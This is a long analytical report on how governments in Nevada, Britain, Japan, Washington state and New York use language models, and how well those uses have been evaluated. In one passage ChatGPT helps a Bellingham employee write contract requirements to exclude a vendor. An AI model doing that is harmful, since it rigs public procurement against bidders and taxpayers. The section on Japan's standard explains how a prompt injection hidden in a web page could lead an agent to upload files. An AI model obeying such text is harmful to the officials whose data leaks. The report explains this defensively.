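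This gives the model more influence than the British summary tool has. The British caseworker still weighs the facts and writes the decision, whereas Nevada's referee starts with a draft ruling in favor of one side. To review it properly, the referee has to check that the testimony supports each finding, that the draft includes all the important testimony, and that it applies the right law.

Carl Stanfield, DETR's technology administrator, told The Nevada Independent that writing a decision took three hours on average and that the tool could produce one within five minutes. In Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), he put the draft at two minutes and the referee's check at three to five. He said that was enough time for the check because referees had taken part in the hearing and knew what to look for.

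A referee who heard a witness may notice that her testimony is missing. But Stanfield also said that a hearing can last up to five hours, and nobody can reread a transcript of that length in five minutes, so the check would depend almost entirely on the referee's memory. A critic quoted in Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* said that the savings would come only if the review was "very cursory".

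### Testing and launch in Nevada

The contract requires the tool to succeed 90% of the time in reviewers' assessments, according to Hoodline's *Nevada Lets Google's Robot Judge Tackle Jobless Appeals Backlog* (2026). News reports do not explain what counts as a success. If success means an acceptable draft decision, the tool could meet the target while producing one bad draft in ten, which the referee would have a few minutes to spot.

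DETR deserves credit for delaying the launch when the tool did not perform well enough. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* attributes the long rollout to disappointing accuracy. Ground News' automated summary of that report adds that DETR found the errors by testing the tool on past appeals, and that two state workers will check each draft before a referee signs it. Two extra reviewers would be a stronger safeguard than the safeguard Stanfield described in 2025, but the whole process would almost certainly take longer than five minutes.

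The tool most likely went live in the spring of 2026, and any earlier use was probably testing, but reports of the launch conflict. Route Fifty wrote in May 2025 as if the tool was already in use. A later Nevada Independent report, which Carson Now reprinted, said that DETR planned to start using it "in the coming weeks", and Hoodline covered the same plans in March 2026. By the start of May, *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion column in The Nevada Independent, said that DETR had rolled it out.

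DETR does not appear to have published any results since then. There is no public count of how many drafts referees have changed or how many decisions the next level of appeal has overturned. The project's total price has risen from roughly $1.38 million in the original contract to $2.6 million.

The column also says that claimants may not know about the tool and cannot opt out. Some state lawmakers have raised similar concerns about transparency and consent. A claimant who knew about the tool could compare the decision with what she said at the hearing, so she would have a better chance of spotting an error than an asylum seeker who never sees the summary.

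### When a court cannot correct the facts

A claimant who loses before the referee can appeal to the state's Board of Review and then to court. Under Nevada's unemployment law, a court must accept the findings of fact if evidence supports them and there was no fraud. It can correct a misreading of the law, but it will not hear the witnesses again and decide whom to believe.

It makes sense for courts to defer to a referee's findings when the referee watched the witnesses and decided what happened. Deference is much harder to justify when a model wrote the findings and the referee checked them for a few minutes, because then perhaps no person decided what happened.

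Omissions are more dangerous here than hallucinations. If the draft falsely says that a worker admitted stealing, no evidence supports the finding and a court can reject it. But suppose a worker resigned after her employer stopped paying her overtime, and the draft mentions only her resignation letter, which gives "personal reasons". The letter is real evidence, so a court may have to accept that she left for personal reasons, even if the referee would have believed her explanation about the overtime. The Board of Review is better able than a court to correct this, provided the claimant notices the omission and appeals in time.

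### Backlogs and inconsistent officials

Delay is the best argument for both tools, because a slow system can do serious harm even if every decision is eventually correct. At the end of 2024, 90,686 British asylum cases were waiting for a first decision, Context reports, and the government had to house many of the claimants. In Nevada, someone who wrongly lost their benefits could wait months for money they needed for rent.

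However, both governments had reduced their backlogs before the main tools went live. Britain's asylum backlog fell from 97,787 at the end of 2023 to about 58,500 in October 2025, six months before the rollout of ACS. In May 2025, Stanfield said Nevada's appeals backlog was "pretty much caught up" and credited the AI project, but DETR had apparently not yet launched the tool.

The time savings are also small compared with the British staffing problem. If both tools saved as much time as they did in the pilots, they would save an hour per case. Over 50,000 cases, that is 50,000 hours, or about a year's work for 30 people. Tuckett reports that 882 asylum decision-makers left between April 2024 and May 2025, typically after about 11 months in the job. Keeping a small fraction of them would have saved as much time, and experienced caseworkers are better at spotting a bad summary.

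Faster initial decisions can also move the backlog to appeals. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports a record 104,400 asylum appeals waiting in 2026, nearly double the number a year earlier. Nobody has established how much of this backlog is due to poor first decisions. Immigration judges have also been trained to use Copilot to outline cases and summarise evidence, so a detail left out of a summary at the first decision could also be missing from one at the appeal. Judges are not supposed to use Copilot for analysis and remain responsible for their rulings.

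Supporters can also point out that human officials are inconsistent. A post on Verfassungsblog acknowledges an argument that AI could reduce errors and unequal treatment in asylum decisions, which are prone to bias and arbitrariness. Tuckett found that 74% of the asylum refusals the Home Office withdrew in 2024, after its own review before an appeal, were wrong or partly flawed. A summary that always covered the same topics might help a tired caseworker remember them all.

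But it would not fix many of the problems Tuckett found, because a model cannot summarise answers that claimants never had the chance to give. His inspectors saw interviewers ask claimants to keep their answers short and fail to explore important facts, partly because of a two-hour time limit.

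## Assistants for whole civil services: the United Kingdom and Japan

Britain and Japan have both given general-purpose assistants to large numbers of officials, and most of what they know about the results comes from asking those officials how much time they saved. Such assistants are harder to evaluate than a tool for one job. When the Home Office tested its asylum summaries, it could compare each one with a transcript. But an official might use an assistant for an email and then a spreadsheet, and there is usually no record of how long either would have taken without it.

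### Twenty-six minutes a day

From 30 September to 31 December 2024, the Government Digital Service (GDS), the central digital team, gave 20,000 staff in 12 British public bodies a licence for Microsoft 365 Copilot. This paid version of Copilot works inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams, and can search any file the user has permission to open. GDS's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports an average saving of 26 minutes a day per user, which would add up to 13 working days a year. In a written statement published by UK Parliament (2025), ministers described the methodology as "robust" and said that AI tools were "liberating civil servants".

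GDS based this figure on users' own estimates, not on timed work. It surveyed users near the end of the trial and received 7,115 replies. Each person chose a range for the time they saved on an average day, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". GDS took the middle of each range, counted the top one as 60 minutes, and averaged the results. Capping the top range probably understates the savings of the heaviest users, but users also had no way to report that Copilot had slowed them down.

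The people who replied also used Copilot more than the rest. Only 2% of them had never used it, whereas about a fifth of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. If everyone who did not reply had saved no time, the average across all 20,000 licences would be about 9 minutes a day. If the replies were accurate, the true average is probably between 9 and 26 minutes.

Users reported saving the most time on drafting documents (24 minutes), compared with 19 minutes on presentations and 9 on communication tasks such as scheduling meetings. About 17% noticed no clear saving. GDS did not count errors, but in its focus groups, policy staff said Copilot struggled with nuance, and a finance official said it often relied on outside data without verifying it. Even so, 82% of users did not want to go back to working without it.

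The Department for Work and Pensions, one of the 12 bodies, ran its own six-month trial with 3,549 staff, according to *Copilot trial* (Markson, 2026). All of them worked in central offices rather than jobcentres. The department's *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* estimates a saving of 19 minutes a day, using a statistical model that analyses several related outcomes together. The department also surveyed staff without licences, which gave it a comparison that GDS lacked. But it did not assign licences at random and had no measurements from before the trial, according to Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction*. The staff who got Copilot may therefore already have differed from those who did not.

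### A week of diaries at the business department

The Department for Business and Trade had 1,000 of the licences. It gave about 70% of them to volunteers and the rest to staff chosen at random. In November 2024, it asked every licence holder to keep a diary for a week. For each task they did with Copilot, they recorded how long it took, how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot, whether they used the output, and whether they would have done the task at all without a licence. Its report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), analyses 300 diaries, about a third of those requested, covering 1,424 tasks.

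The last two questions greatly changed the estimated savings for some tasks. If someone spent 20 minutes making an image and then threw it away, the department counted this as 20 minutes lost, whatever the person thought they had saved. It did the same for tasks that people did only because they had Copilot. The average saving for data analysis fell from 2 hours a task to 0.6, and generating images went from a saving of 1.5 hours to a loss of half an hour. Scheduling lost 0.6 hours. The saving for drafting documents fell only slightly, from 1.5 hours to 1.3.

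Multiplying each average by the number of tasks gives a total saving of about 1,400 hours before these adjustments and about 610 after them. Per diarist, the saving falls from nearly an hour per working day to about 24 minutes. The lower figure is close to GDS's 26 minutes, but this may be a coincidence, because GDS did not ask people to subtract discarded or extra work. The department's method is also a little harsh, because it treats extra work as pure loss, even though a summary of a meeting that nobody would otherwise have written up can still be worth having.

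When the department asked about hallucinations, 22% of respondents said they had come across false or misleading information presented as fact, and 43% said they had not. Some of the 43% may have missed errors, since people only notice an error if they check for it or already know the answer. Some interviewees admitted that they might not review an output thoroughly if it was only for their own use. People who used Copilot only to polish the tone of their own emails did not report hallucinations, probably because they had supplied all the facts.

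### Eleven people at their screens

To check whether the diaries were reliable, researchers at the department watched 11 people work in February and March 2025. Six analysed a fictional dataset in Excel and presented the results on a PowerPoint slide, three with Copilot and three without. The other five compared two reports and wrote a short email about them, three with Copilot and two without. A second analyst scored the work out of five without knowing who had used Copilot.

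| Task | Average saving in the diaries | Observed time with Copilot | Observed time without | Accuracy with / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 36 minutes | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 / 2.7 |
| Presentations | None | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 / 5 |
| Summarising reports | 48 minutes | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 / 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 12 minutes | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 / 4 |

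Copilot users finished the summarising task in less than a third of the time and made fewer mistakes. In Excel they were slower and less accurate, although the diaries had shown a considerable time saving for data analysis. They finished the slide almost eight minutes sooner, but it was so much worse that someone would have had to redo it, so measuring only time would have been misleading. For emails, the average saving in the diaries was 12 minutes, which is longer than the whole task took in the test. Real emails may be longer than the one in the test, but that saving still seems large.

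The Department for Business and Trade concluded that the two methods showed similar trends, and that bias had therefore had little effect on the reported savings. That conclusion is too generous, because the results conflicted for two of the four tasks. But 11 people are far too few to prove the diaries wrong. Some of the scores may come from only two people, since three people could average 1.5 only if the analyst gave half marks. The test also used the early 2025 version of Copilot, and language models have since become much better at data analysis.

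### Why estimates and observation diverge

Someone who reports a time saving has to guess how long the task would have taken without help. A person who finishes a briefing in 40 minutes cannot know whether it would otherwise have taken 60 or 90. Guesses of the saving probably tend to be too high, because getting a first draft within seconds is memorable, while the small corrections afterwards are easy to forget. The person may also not know how much time others spend correcting the work. If a manager spends 15 minutes fixing a wrong figure, that time will not appear in the Copilot user's diary.

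Observed tests can understate the time Copilot saves. In the diaries, officials recorded tasks for which they had chosen to use Copilot, and an experienced analyst would learn to avoid it for jobs it does badly. In the test, they had to use it for whatever tasks the researchers set. Copilot could therefore have saved time on the data analysis officials normally gave it and still slowed them down on an unfamiliar dataset.

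Even an accurate figure for minutes saved would not show how much more work a department gets done. The business department found no robust evidence of higher productivity, though it collected little data on this, and colleagues without licences had not noticed any improvement. Some users said they spent the saved time on strategic work, and others on training or a lunchtime walk, which may benefit the employee but does not count towards a savings target.

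The department could have run a stronger test. It had assigned about 300 Copilot licences at random, so it could have compared those people's finished work and corrections over three months with those of similar colleagues who got no licence. This would have avoided most of the guesswork. Instead, it used the random group mainly to make its sample more representative, and interviewed or observed only 11 people without Copilot.

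For some neurodiverse and disabled staff, a Copilot licence could be worth its price even if it saved them only a few minutes a day. Neurodiverse users were more likely than others to recommend Copilot, and one with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder said that it had "levelled the playing field". A user with a hearing disability no longer had to concentrate so hard in meetings for fear of missing something. The department has not yet shown whether a licence is worth its price for other staff. Morrall (2025), in *Understanding the evaluation's role in measuring the impact of AI interventions*, promised a cost-benefit analysis, but the published evaluation leaves it for later.

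### Redbox and narrower tools

The business department was also running its own version of Redbox, a chat tool for summarising documents and drafting briefings. The government's in-house AI team, the Incubator for AI (i.AI), had built Redbox and released its code for anyone to use. *How generative AI is accelerating outcomes in DBT* (Laing, 2024) described promising early results from the department's version.

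In 2025, i.AI stopped developing Redbox because, according to Neowin's *UK government says AI has been successful so far*, the government already had similar tools in the packages it bought from Microsoft. The UK government's announcement, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, reports that the Copilot trial found a possible saving of two weeks a year for each official. It does not mention that this figure came from participants' own estimates.

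HeadTopics' *Whitehall AI Survey Reveals Civil Servant Usage Amid Speechwriter Controversy* reports that, in the business department's later study of Redbox, the tool saved time on tasks such as research, but data analysis took longer. This fits what the researchers saw with Copilot in Excel. The news account gives no sample size, minutes saved or count of errors, so readers can't judge how large the slowdown was or whether it could be due to chance.

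By February 2026, the Department for Business and Trade had turned its version of Redbox into DBT Assist, a set of tools for specific jobs. The department's *From Redbox to Assist* (2026) describes one tool that checks the quality of submissions, the papers that officials send to ministers for a decision, and another that gathers information about companies. A third, for looking up precedents for trade negotiations, was still in development. The department has since become the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, as Apolitical's *DBT Assist* notes, but the tools have kept the old initials.

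The change makes testing much easier. For example, staff could test the submissions checker by inserting 50 known mistakes into old submissions and counting how many it finds. A blank chat window has no equivalent test, because nobody knows in advance what people will ask it to do.

### An hour a week across the civil service

In autumn 2025, the Cabinet Office asked the whole civil service about AI for the first time. It added two questions to its annual staff survey (Dunton, *People Survey 2025*, 2026), although the survey was shorter than the previous year's (Cabinet Office, *Civil Service People Survey 2025*, 2026). Of those who answered, 27% thought using AI tools saved them at least an hour a week (Government Transformation, *Quarter of civil servants say AI saves them at least an hour*).

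This survey has a much better sample than the Copilot trials, with 343,961 respondents from 102 organisations, including people who have never used an assistant and people who dislike them. The threshold is also low, since an hour a week is 12 minutes a day, less than half the average GDS reported. HeadTopics gives shares of 57% at the science and technology department, 54% at the business department and 50% at the Treasury. Those departments employ many people who read and write documents, while much of the wider civil service works in prisons, jobcentres and border posts.

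The other 73% include officials who have no access to a tool, who never tried one, or who save 40 minutes a week, so AI did not fail for all of them. The figure also has the same weakness as the others, because it relies on people's own estimates of their time.

### Consult and its F1 score

Consult, another i.AI tool, sorts responses to public consultations by theme. The UK government tested it against human analysts on responses to a call for views by the Independent Water Commission, which was reviewing the water industry in England and Wales. The government reports F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.82.

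An F1 score combines two measures of agreement. Suppose that human analysts put 100 responses under the theme "water bills". Consult also puts 100 there, and 80 of them are the same. Precision is the share of Consult's choices that the analysts agree with, in this case 80%. Recall is the share of the analysts' choices that Consult also found, which is 80% too. The F1 score is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum:

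F1 = 2 × (0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8

A score of 1 would mean complete agreement. A score near 0.8 is respectable for this kind of work, because two human analysts often disagree about how to classify a rambling response. To judge the score properly, a reader would need to know how well two people agree when classifying the same responses.

Quite different combinations of precision and recall can also produce the same F1 score. A tool with 95% precision and 69% recall still has an F1 of about 0.8, but it has missed almost a third of the responses that belong under the theme. In a consultation, missing responses is worse than including a few irrelevant ones, because an official reading through the theme will soon notice those. English courts expect public bodies to consider responses conscientiously before they decide, which officials can hardly do if they never saw the arguments. The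 government should therefore publish precision and recall separately.

Consult can also get a good F1 score when its list of themes is incomplete, so officials could miss a point that only one person makes. DOGE's plan for grouping comments on US regulations carried the same risk. Officials can reduce it by reading a sample of responses from each theme and every response that fits no theme.

Neowin reports that Consult is expected to save up to £20 million in staff costs. This is a forecast, but it concerns work that departments already do and whose cost they can look up.

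### Gennai in Japan

Japan's Digital Agency has built Gennai, a single platform that gives officials across central government access to language models for jobs such as drafting, summarising and translation. About 180,000 officials are eligible to use it, nine times the number of licences in the British trial, though Mynavi News points out that this is not the number of users.

The agency surveyed officials online in August and September 2026. According to Jiji Press's *Generative AI Reduces Working Hours for Japan Govt Staff*, the average saving across 6,439 valid responses was 110 minutes a week, or 22 minutes a day. About 35% said their working hours had remained largely the same.

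UA.News' *In Japan, AI saved civil servants 110 minutes of work per week* reports that 10.4% of respondents used Gennai almost daily, 11% three or four times a week, and 26.4% once or twice a week. Another 31.2% used it rarely or not at all. Fewer than half of the respondents therefore used it every week. The respondents were less than 4% of the 180,000 people eligible to use Gennai. People who never use it probably had less reason to answer the survey, so the share of regular users among everyone eligible is likely to be lower.

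The answers about use and time saved are somewhat inconsistent. About 48% of respondents used Gennai at least once a week, but 54% said it saved them at least an hour a week. Some people may use it only twice a month for very long jobs, some may have overestimated the time they saved, or the two percentages may cover different groups of respondents.

The average depends heavily on a few respondents who reported large savings. Using the middle of each range, with the top range counted as ten hours and everyone who did not report saving an hour counted as zero, gives 111 minutes, so the agency most likely used a method similar to the British one. On that calculation, the 8.4% of respondents who said they saved five hours or more account for nearly 40% of the total. If they actually saved half as much as they reported, the average would fall to about 90 minutes.

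The similarity of the British and Japanese averages (26, 19 and 22 minutes a day) is weaker evidence than it appears, because all three rely on users' reports and at least two probably used midpoints of ranges. A shared bias would push them in the same direction.

### From answers to actions

The Japanese survey predates the biggest change, the introduction of Agent Chat, which the Digital Agency began on 20 October 2026. An official gives Agent Chat one instruction, and an AI agent gathers information, organises it and produces a finished document. A more powerful tool, Gennai Workshop, should follow by about December. The agency compares the two to Anthropic's Claude Cowork and Claude Code. The Workshop can carry out tens or hundreds of steps in a row, including running commands and visiting websites. Officials with no programming knowledge will be able to build prototype web applications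 with it.

Officials can also write "skills" for the agents, which set out the procedure for a job, the criteria for judgment, the reference material, and how to handle exceptions. The agency wants experienced staff to record what they know as skills before they change posts or retire, and to share them through a library open to every ministry. This would be valuable in any large bureaucracy, but if a skill contains an out-of-date income limit, everyone who downloads it will get the same wrong result. As with a fixed formula, an official who spots the error has found it for everyone, but correcting it is harder if other ministries have modified their copies.

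The Digital Agency is also testing a tool that drafts answers to parliamentary questions. This is closer to policy work than summarising a document, because a minister may read the answer aloud and have to stand by it. A draft that closely follows last year's answer may look safe but be wrong if the policy has since changed, so the official who checks it needs to know the current position and cannot rely on earlier answers.

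### The 53-page standard

With the agents, the Digital Agency issued a standard of 53 pages on governance, security and safety, which it wrote with the help of Japan's AI Safety Institute. The standard divides responsibility among three groups:

| Group | Main duties reported by Mynavi News |
|---|---|
| Users | Do not trust output unconditionally, and make sure that a person checks it and makes the judgment |
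| Administrators in each ministry | Keep track of use and costs, and put safety measures in place |
| Developers of Gennai | Separate permissions, control changes, deal with vulnerabilities and keep an audit trail |

The division is sensible because users can do very little about some risks, such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model will read. Suppose an official asks an agent to compare subsidy schemes on ten websites, and one page contains hidden text telling the agent to upload the files in its folder. The model receives the official's request and the hidden text as words in the same prompt, and it may follow both. The official sees only the finished comparison table, so telling them to be careful will not help much. A developer, however, can prevent the agent from uploading files or make it ask for permission first.

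The duties of users look harder to fulfil. Officials can reasonably be asked to check one draft letter, but nobody will follow several hundred steps one by one. The Workshop adds to the difficulty because it is meant for people who cannot program. An official who has never written code is in a weaker position than Minnesota's linguists checking a translation. They can see whether an application opens and gives a plausible answer, but not whether it stores personal data safely or fails in unusual cases. A programmer needs to review anything beyond a prototype.

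### Testing afterwards or setting rules at the start

Britain also had written rules, but the business department's evaluation found that some Copilot users had not read the security guidance or thought it did not apply to them. Others confused the paid Copilot with the free chat version and avoided using it for work that was allowed. No interviewee mentioned the disclaimer that the department wanted on work done with AI, although some users added it during the observed tasks. Japanese officials may be more diligent, but some of the 180,000 may still not read the 53-page standard. Its rules for developers are more dependable, because limits on an agent's permissions work even if the user does not know about them.

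The British approach produced findings that no written standard could have supplied, such as the poor results in Excel. But the business department did not publish its evaluation until August 2025, about eight months after the trial ended. Microsoft had had time to change the product by then, so a department that warned its staff about spreadsheets would have been describing an old version.

Japan plans to evaluate Gennai as well. The agency is treating the 2026 financial year, which ends in March 2027, as a trial and will examine costs, benefits and model performance before considering full use. By then it will have about five months of evidence on Agent Chat and at most four on the Workshop. It also intends to release the software for local governments and companies around February 2027, so other organisations could start using it before the agency has finished evaluating it.

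The audit trail could make this evaluation much better than another survey if it records what each agent did and when a person intervened. The agency could then count how often officials stopped an agent, corrected its work or approved it within seconds. It could also have specialists check a few hundred finished jobs against the original documents. This would give Japan an error rate from real work, which neither country has published for its general assistant.

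## City and local governments

Reporters in Washington state have read thousands of pages of city employees' conversations with ChatGPT, which are public records. Nate Sanford, who reports for the public broadcasters KNKX and Cascade PBS, asked nearly a dozen cities for two years' worth. Everett and Bellingham, two mid-sized cities north of Seattle, replied fastest and most fully.

### What city staff asked ChatGPT to write

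Most of the requests were routine, such as debugging code, formatting spreadsheets, summarising meeting notes and softening the tone of emails (Sanford, 2025, *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work*). Some were closer to policy, as when planners in both cities asked ChatGPT to update parts of their comprehensive plans, the long documents that guide a city's development.

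Some finished documents contained very little human writing. A staff member for Everett's mayor, Cassie Franklin, gave ChatGPT a three-sentence prompt, and it wrote the entire letter in which she urged a congressman to co-sponsor a bill on police drones. In Bellingham, resident Bre Garcia emailed the city to complain that it had not ploughed her street after heavy snow. Sanford (2025), in *As Washington state government officials embrace AI, policies are still catching up*, reports that an employee pasted her email into ChatGPT, asked for a reply saying that crews had been out, and added four words to the result. Other drafts changed a lot before use. A speech that Franklin gave at a transit meeting only vaguely resembled ChatGPT's version.

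Everett also used ChatGPT to write large parts of an application for $7 million in federal housing money, and to draft more than 20 letters of support for senators, state representatives and local bodies to sign. The city submitted 23 letters, nearly all identical to ChatGPT's drafts. Applicants often draft such letters for their supporters, but making 23 of them sound different used to take some effort. The letters are now weaker evidence to funders that each supporter has a separate interest in the project.

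ChatGPT made many mistakes in this work, including made-up passenger figures for Bellingham's airport and a citation to a state law that does not exist. Similar fabrications have appeared in published government reports elsewhere. When an Everett employee asked for the main themes in public comments on the city's draft plan, ChatGPT grouped 29 comments together and described them as showing "significant concerns" about the pace of development. The employee, who had looked at the comments, replied that most supported more housing. An official can check 29 comments in a few minutes but could not check the 100,000 that DOGE's tool for federal rules was meant to handle.

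Sanford found that staff had corrected most of the errors in drafts of official documents. Everett's council later approved plan updates that included large paragraphs from ChatGPT, and the published version appears to contain no factual mistakes. This is good evidence that ordinary human review can work, but the logs mostly show the mistakes that staff noticed. Measuring the true error rate would require an independent check of the finished documents.

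### Missing labels and missing records

Under Washington's 2023 guidelines, state agencies should label all AI-generated content used in government business with the model, the exact prompt and the name of the person who reviewed the output. MRSC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policies and Resources for Local Governments* suggests that cities may find the guidelines useful too. Everett's guidance, from mid-2024, covered only AI material released to outside audiences "for the purpose of public policy decision making". Bellingham had no formal policy. None of the records Sanford reviewed included a disclosure, and Franklin's drone letter went out without one in spring 2025, after Everett had issued its guidance.

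Don Burdick, Bellingham's IT director, argued that employees who review a chatbot's text take responsibility for it, so they do not need to disclose where it came from. That makes clear who is to blame for a mistake, but it does not answer Garcia's objection that she could not tell whether anybody had seriously thought about her email. But labeling every email whose grammar was improved with AI would soon make the labels meaningless. Everett's newer draft policy takes a sensible middle course by recommending that staff cite AI when they use it for "more than mere language refinement".

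The reporters could see only saved conversations. Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, had used ChatGPT without logging in, so there was no history to release. She said the work was "transitory" and that she believed the state's record-keeping law did not cover such work. She said she now makes sure to log in. Staff also gave ChatGPT material that should have stayed inside the city. One employee pasted in Bellingham's code for tracking homeless encampments, and a police detective's conversations contained information about an open case.

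Bellingham's draft AI policy also came partly from ChatGPT. Seven of its ten guiding principles appear to copy some of the chatbot's wording, though Burdick said staff had vetted the output. In one prompt, the city asked for "an example ai policy for a city government". Such a request can produce reasonable general principles, but not the details staff most need, such as which city databases they must never paste into a prompt. Reporters in Chattanooga, Tennessee, later found that their city had also used AI to write its AI policy, according to Cascade PBS's *Stories on city employees’ AI use in WA leads to impact nationwide*.

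### A contract written to favour one bidder

The most serious case in the records concerns Bellingham's search for new utility billing software. In March 2025 the employee managing the project asked ChatGPT for contract requirements that would "favor" one company, VertexOne, over another, Origin SmartCity. The employee later asked it to reword a requirement to exclude Origin "without explicitly saying so". KNKX's *Bellingham staffer asked ChatGPT to ‘exclude’ vendor from city contract* (2026) reports that ChatGPT complied without objecting. At least 16 of the 350 requirements in the final document match ChatGPT's output word for word.

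VertexOne won with 275 points to Origin's 190, although its estimated price of $2.5 million was about $1 million higher. The biased requirements may not have decided the result, because the employee had written before the city invited bids that VertexOne was "by far everyone's strong preference" on technology. The records show no financial motive.

A more accurate model would not have prevented the bias, because the employee had asked for it. Human review did not prevent it either, since the same employee reviewed the drafts and sat on the selection committee. The other members presumably saw neutral-looking technical requirements without the prompts that had produced them. A lawyer who specialises in procurement fraud told KNKX that such cases usually come to light through a whistleblower. Here the chat log provided the evidence, which is a strong argument for keeping prompts. The city opened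 an independent investigation after the reporters' questions in December 2025 and expected it to finish early in 2026, but does not appear to have published the outcome.

### After the records came out

Everett was already tightening its rules when the stories appeared in August 2025. It told staff to use only the government version of Microsoft's Copilot unless they had an exemption. Bellingham encouraged Copilot but still allowed other chatbots. In March 2026 Seattle paused its citywide Copilot rollout, though 500 employees already testing the tool could continue, according to OPB's *Seattle mayor pumps the brakes on the city’s AI chatbot adoption* (2026). Two months later, the Seattle Mayor's Office (2026) said that a City AI Officer, a new post, would coordinate the use of AI across departments and answer for it publicly.

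The clearest response to the reporting came from Snohomish County, which includes Everett. Over three weekends in spring 2026, 29 randomly selected residents studied the county's use of AI and voted on policy recommendations. Thirty-five won the required 80% support, according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026). One would require staff to disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails, and another would create an oversight board of independent experts, residents and county employees. The county council said it would consider turning the recommendations into law.

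One group proposed that the county stop using any system with an error rate above 15%, while others preferred a limit nearer 5%. The county would first have to decide what counts as an error, since a wrong bus time matters less than a wrong deadline for an appeal. A random sample of 100 outputs would usually be enough to tell a 5% error rate from a 15% one, and checking them at ten minutes each would take only about 17 hours. The residents never heard from the employees who would do this checking, because the county executive kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence.

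### New York's chatbot for businesses

New York City's MyCity chatbot answered the public directly, whereas employees in Everett and Bellingham could read ChatGPT's answers before residents did. Mayor Eric Adams announced the chatbot in October 2023 as a guide to the city's rules for business owners. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages", according to THE CITY's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024).

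The newsrooms The Markup and THE CITY tested the chatbot in early 2024. When asked whether an employer could take a cut of workers' tips, which is illegal, it answered, "yes, you can take a cut of your worker's tips". Futurism notes that the chatbot correctly explained how employers and workers must report tips. VICE's *Zohran Mamdani Discontinues NYC’s Troubled Chatbot* recounts that it also gave landlords unlawful advice about tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a form of federal rent assistance.

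A chatbot can make this kind of mistake even when its source pages are good. A page about reporting tips, for example, may not mention who is allowed to keep them. If the software retrieves that page, the model can make up a plausible answer from text that is related to the question but doesn't answer it. This probably explains the answer about tips, but confirming it would require the passages that the software retrieved. Workers and tenants stood to lose the most, and they might never have known that a chatbot was involved.

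The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that Adams acknowledged the problems but kept the chatbot running, saying that it needed real-world use to improve. Nevada, by contrast, held back its tool for unemployment appeals when tests went badly. New York added a warning to check answers against the linked pages and not to treat them as legal advice. The links were useful, but the warning left the checking to people who had asked because they did not know the law. A shop owner who still has to read the city's pages on tips gains little from the chatbot. City lawyers could have written a few hundred questions with known answers and tested the chatbot on them before the launch and after every change.

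Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in January 2026, called the chatbot "unusable" and said he would end it to help close a budget gap (The Markup, *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*, 2026). He put its cost at around half a million dollars. Route Fifty's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that building the chatbot's foundations alone had cost nearly $600,000, that its maintenance cost was unclear, and that the city had not yet set a date for taking it down. VICE describes it as already gone but gives no date.

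The chatbot was a small part of MyCity, an overhaul of the city's digital services that relied heavily on outside contractors. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* found that the city had spent $100 million on MyCity and had managed the project and its contracts poorly. In July 2026, Mamdani launched a team to build digital services quickly, according to *Mayor Mamdani Launches “Public Interest Technology (Pit) Crew”* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2026).

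### Newer tests on the public's questions

Models have improved since 2024, and a current one would probably make fewer mistakes like the answer on tips, but they are still unreliable on public-service questions. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, tested leading models on tens of thousands of these questions. According to *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026), the institute found that the answers were inconsistent and sometimes inaccurate, and that the models repeatedly failed to indicate gaps in their information.

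Einarsson and colleagues ran a test in Iceland before the launch of a state-funded service that answers questions about the European Union. Iceland was preparing for a referendum in August 2026 on whether to resume membership talks. The researchers had Google's Gemini answer 287 questions twice, once from about 670 expert-written articles and once by searching the open web. Five specialists then scored 449 of the answers and flagged any cited source they considered unfit.

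| | Expert-written articles | Open web search |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Often lacked the answer | Answered more questions |
| When material was missing | The model declined to answer | The model nearly always found something |
| Problem with sources | Some were out of date | 35% of reviewed answers cited at least one flagged source |

The specialists flagged web sources mostly because they were untrustworthy or irrelevant. Well-written answers were no more likely to have good sources, so readers could not have judged the sources by the quality of the prose. Listing trusted websites in the prompt raised their share of citations only from 12% to 21%, so a service that wants to use only certain sites needs software that blocks the others.

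The articles dated from 2011 to 2013, which explains why they so often lacked an answer. A city with up-to-date pages should have its chatbot search only those pages and refer people to an employee when they do not contain the answer. MyCity's record suggests that the model will not always refer people when it should, so any test should include questions that the city's pages cannot answer.

The Icelandic results are a limited guide to real use. A language model wrote the questions from material about the referendum debate, and another model checked that each question made sense on its own. But members of the public often leave out the most important fact, such as whether they rent or own their home. The study also concentrated on the quality of sources, so the 35% figure is not a rate of wrong answers.

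### Notes on social workers' visits

Many British councils have given social workers tools that record a visit or assessment, transcribe it and use a language model to draft the case note, which the social worker then corrects. Errors are easier to catch than with a public chatbot, because the reviewer was in the room. But the software can mistranscribe a name or a symptom, and the model can then put the error into a fluent sentence that seems reasonable a week later. If the council deletes the recording, nobody can settle a later dispute about what a parent or patient said.

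Even a careful social worker cannot see some faults in a model's summaries of case notes. In a test published in 2025, Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics took real notes on 617 people receiving adult social care, made copies that changed only the person's sex, and had several models summarise both versions. Google's Gemma used words such as "disabled" and "complex" more often for men, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference. If a council used summaries like Gemma's to allocate care, women could receive less than men with the same needs.

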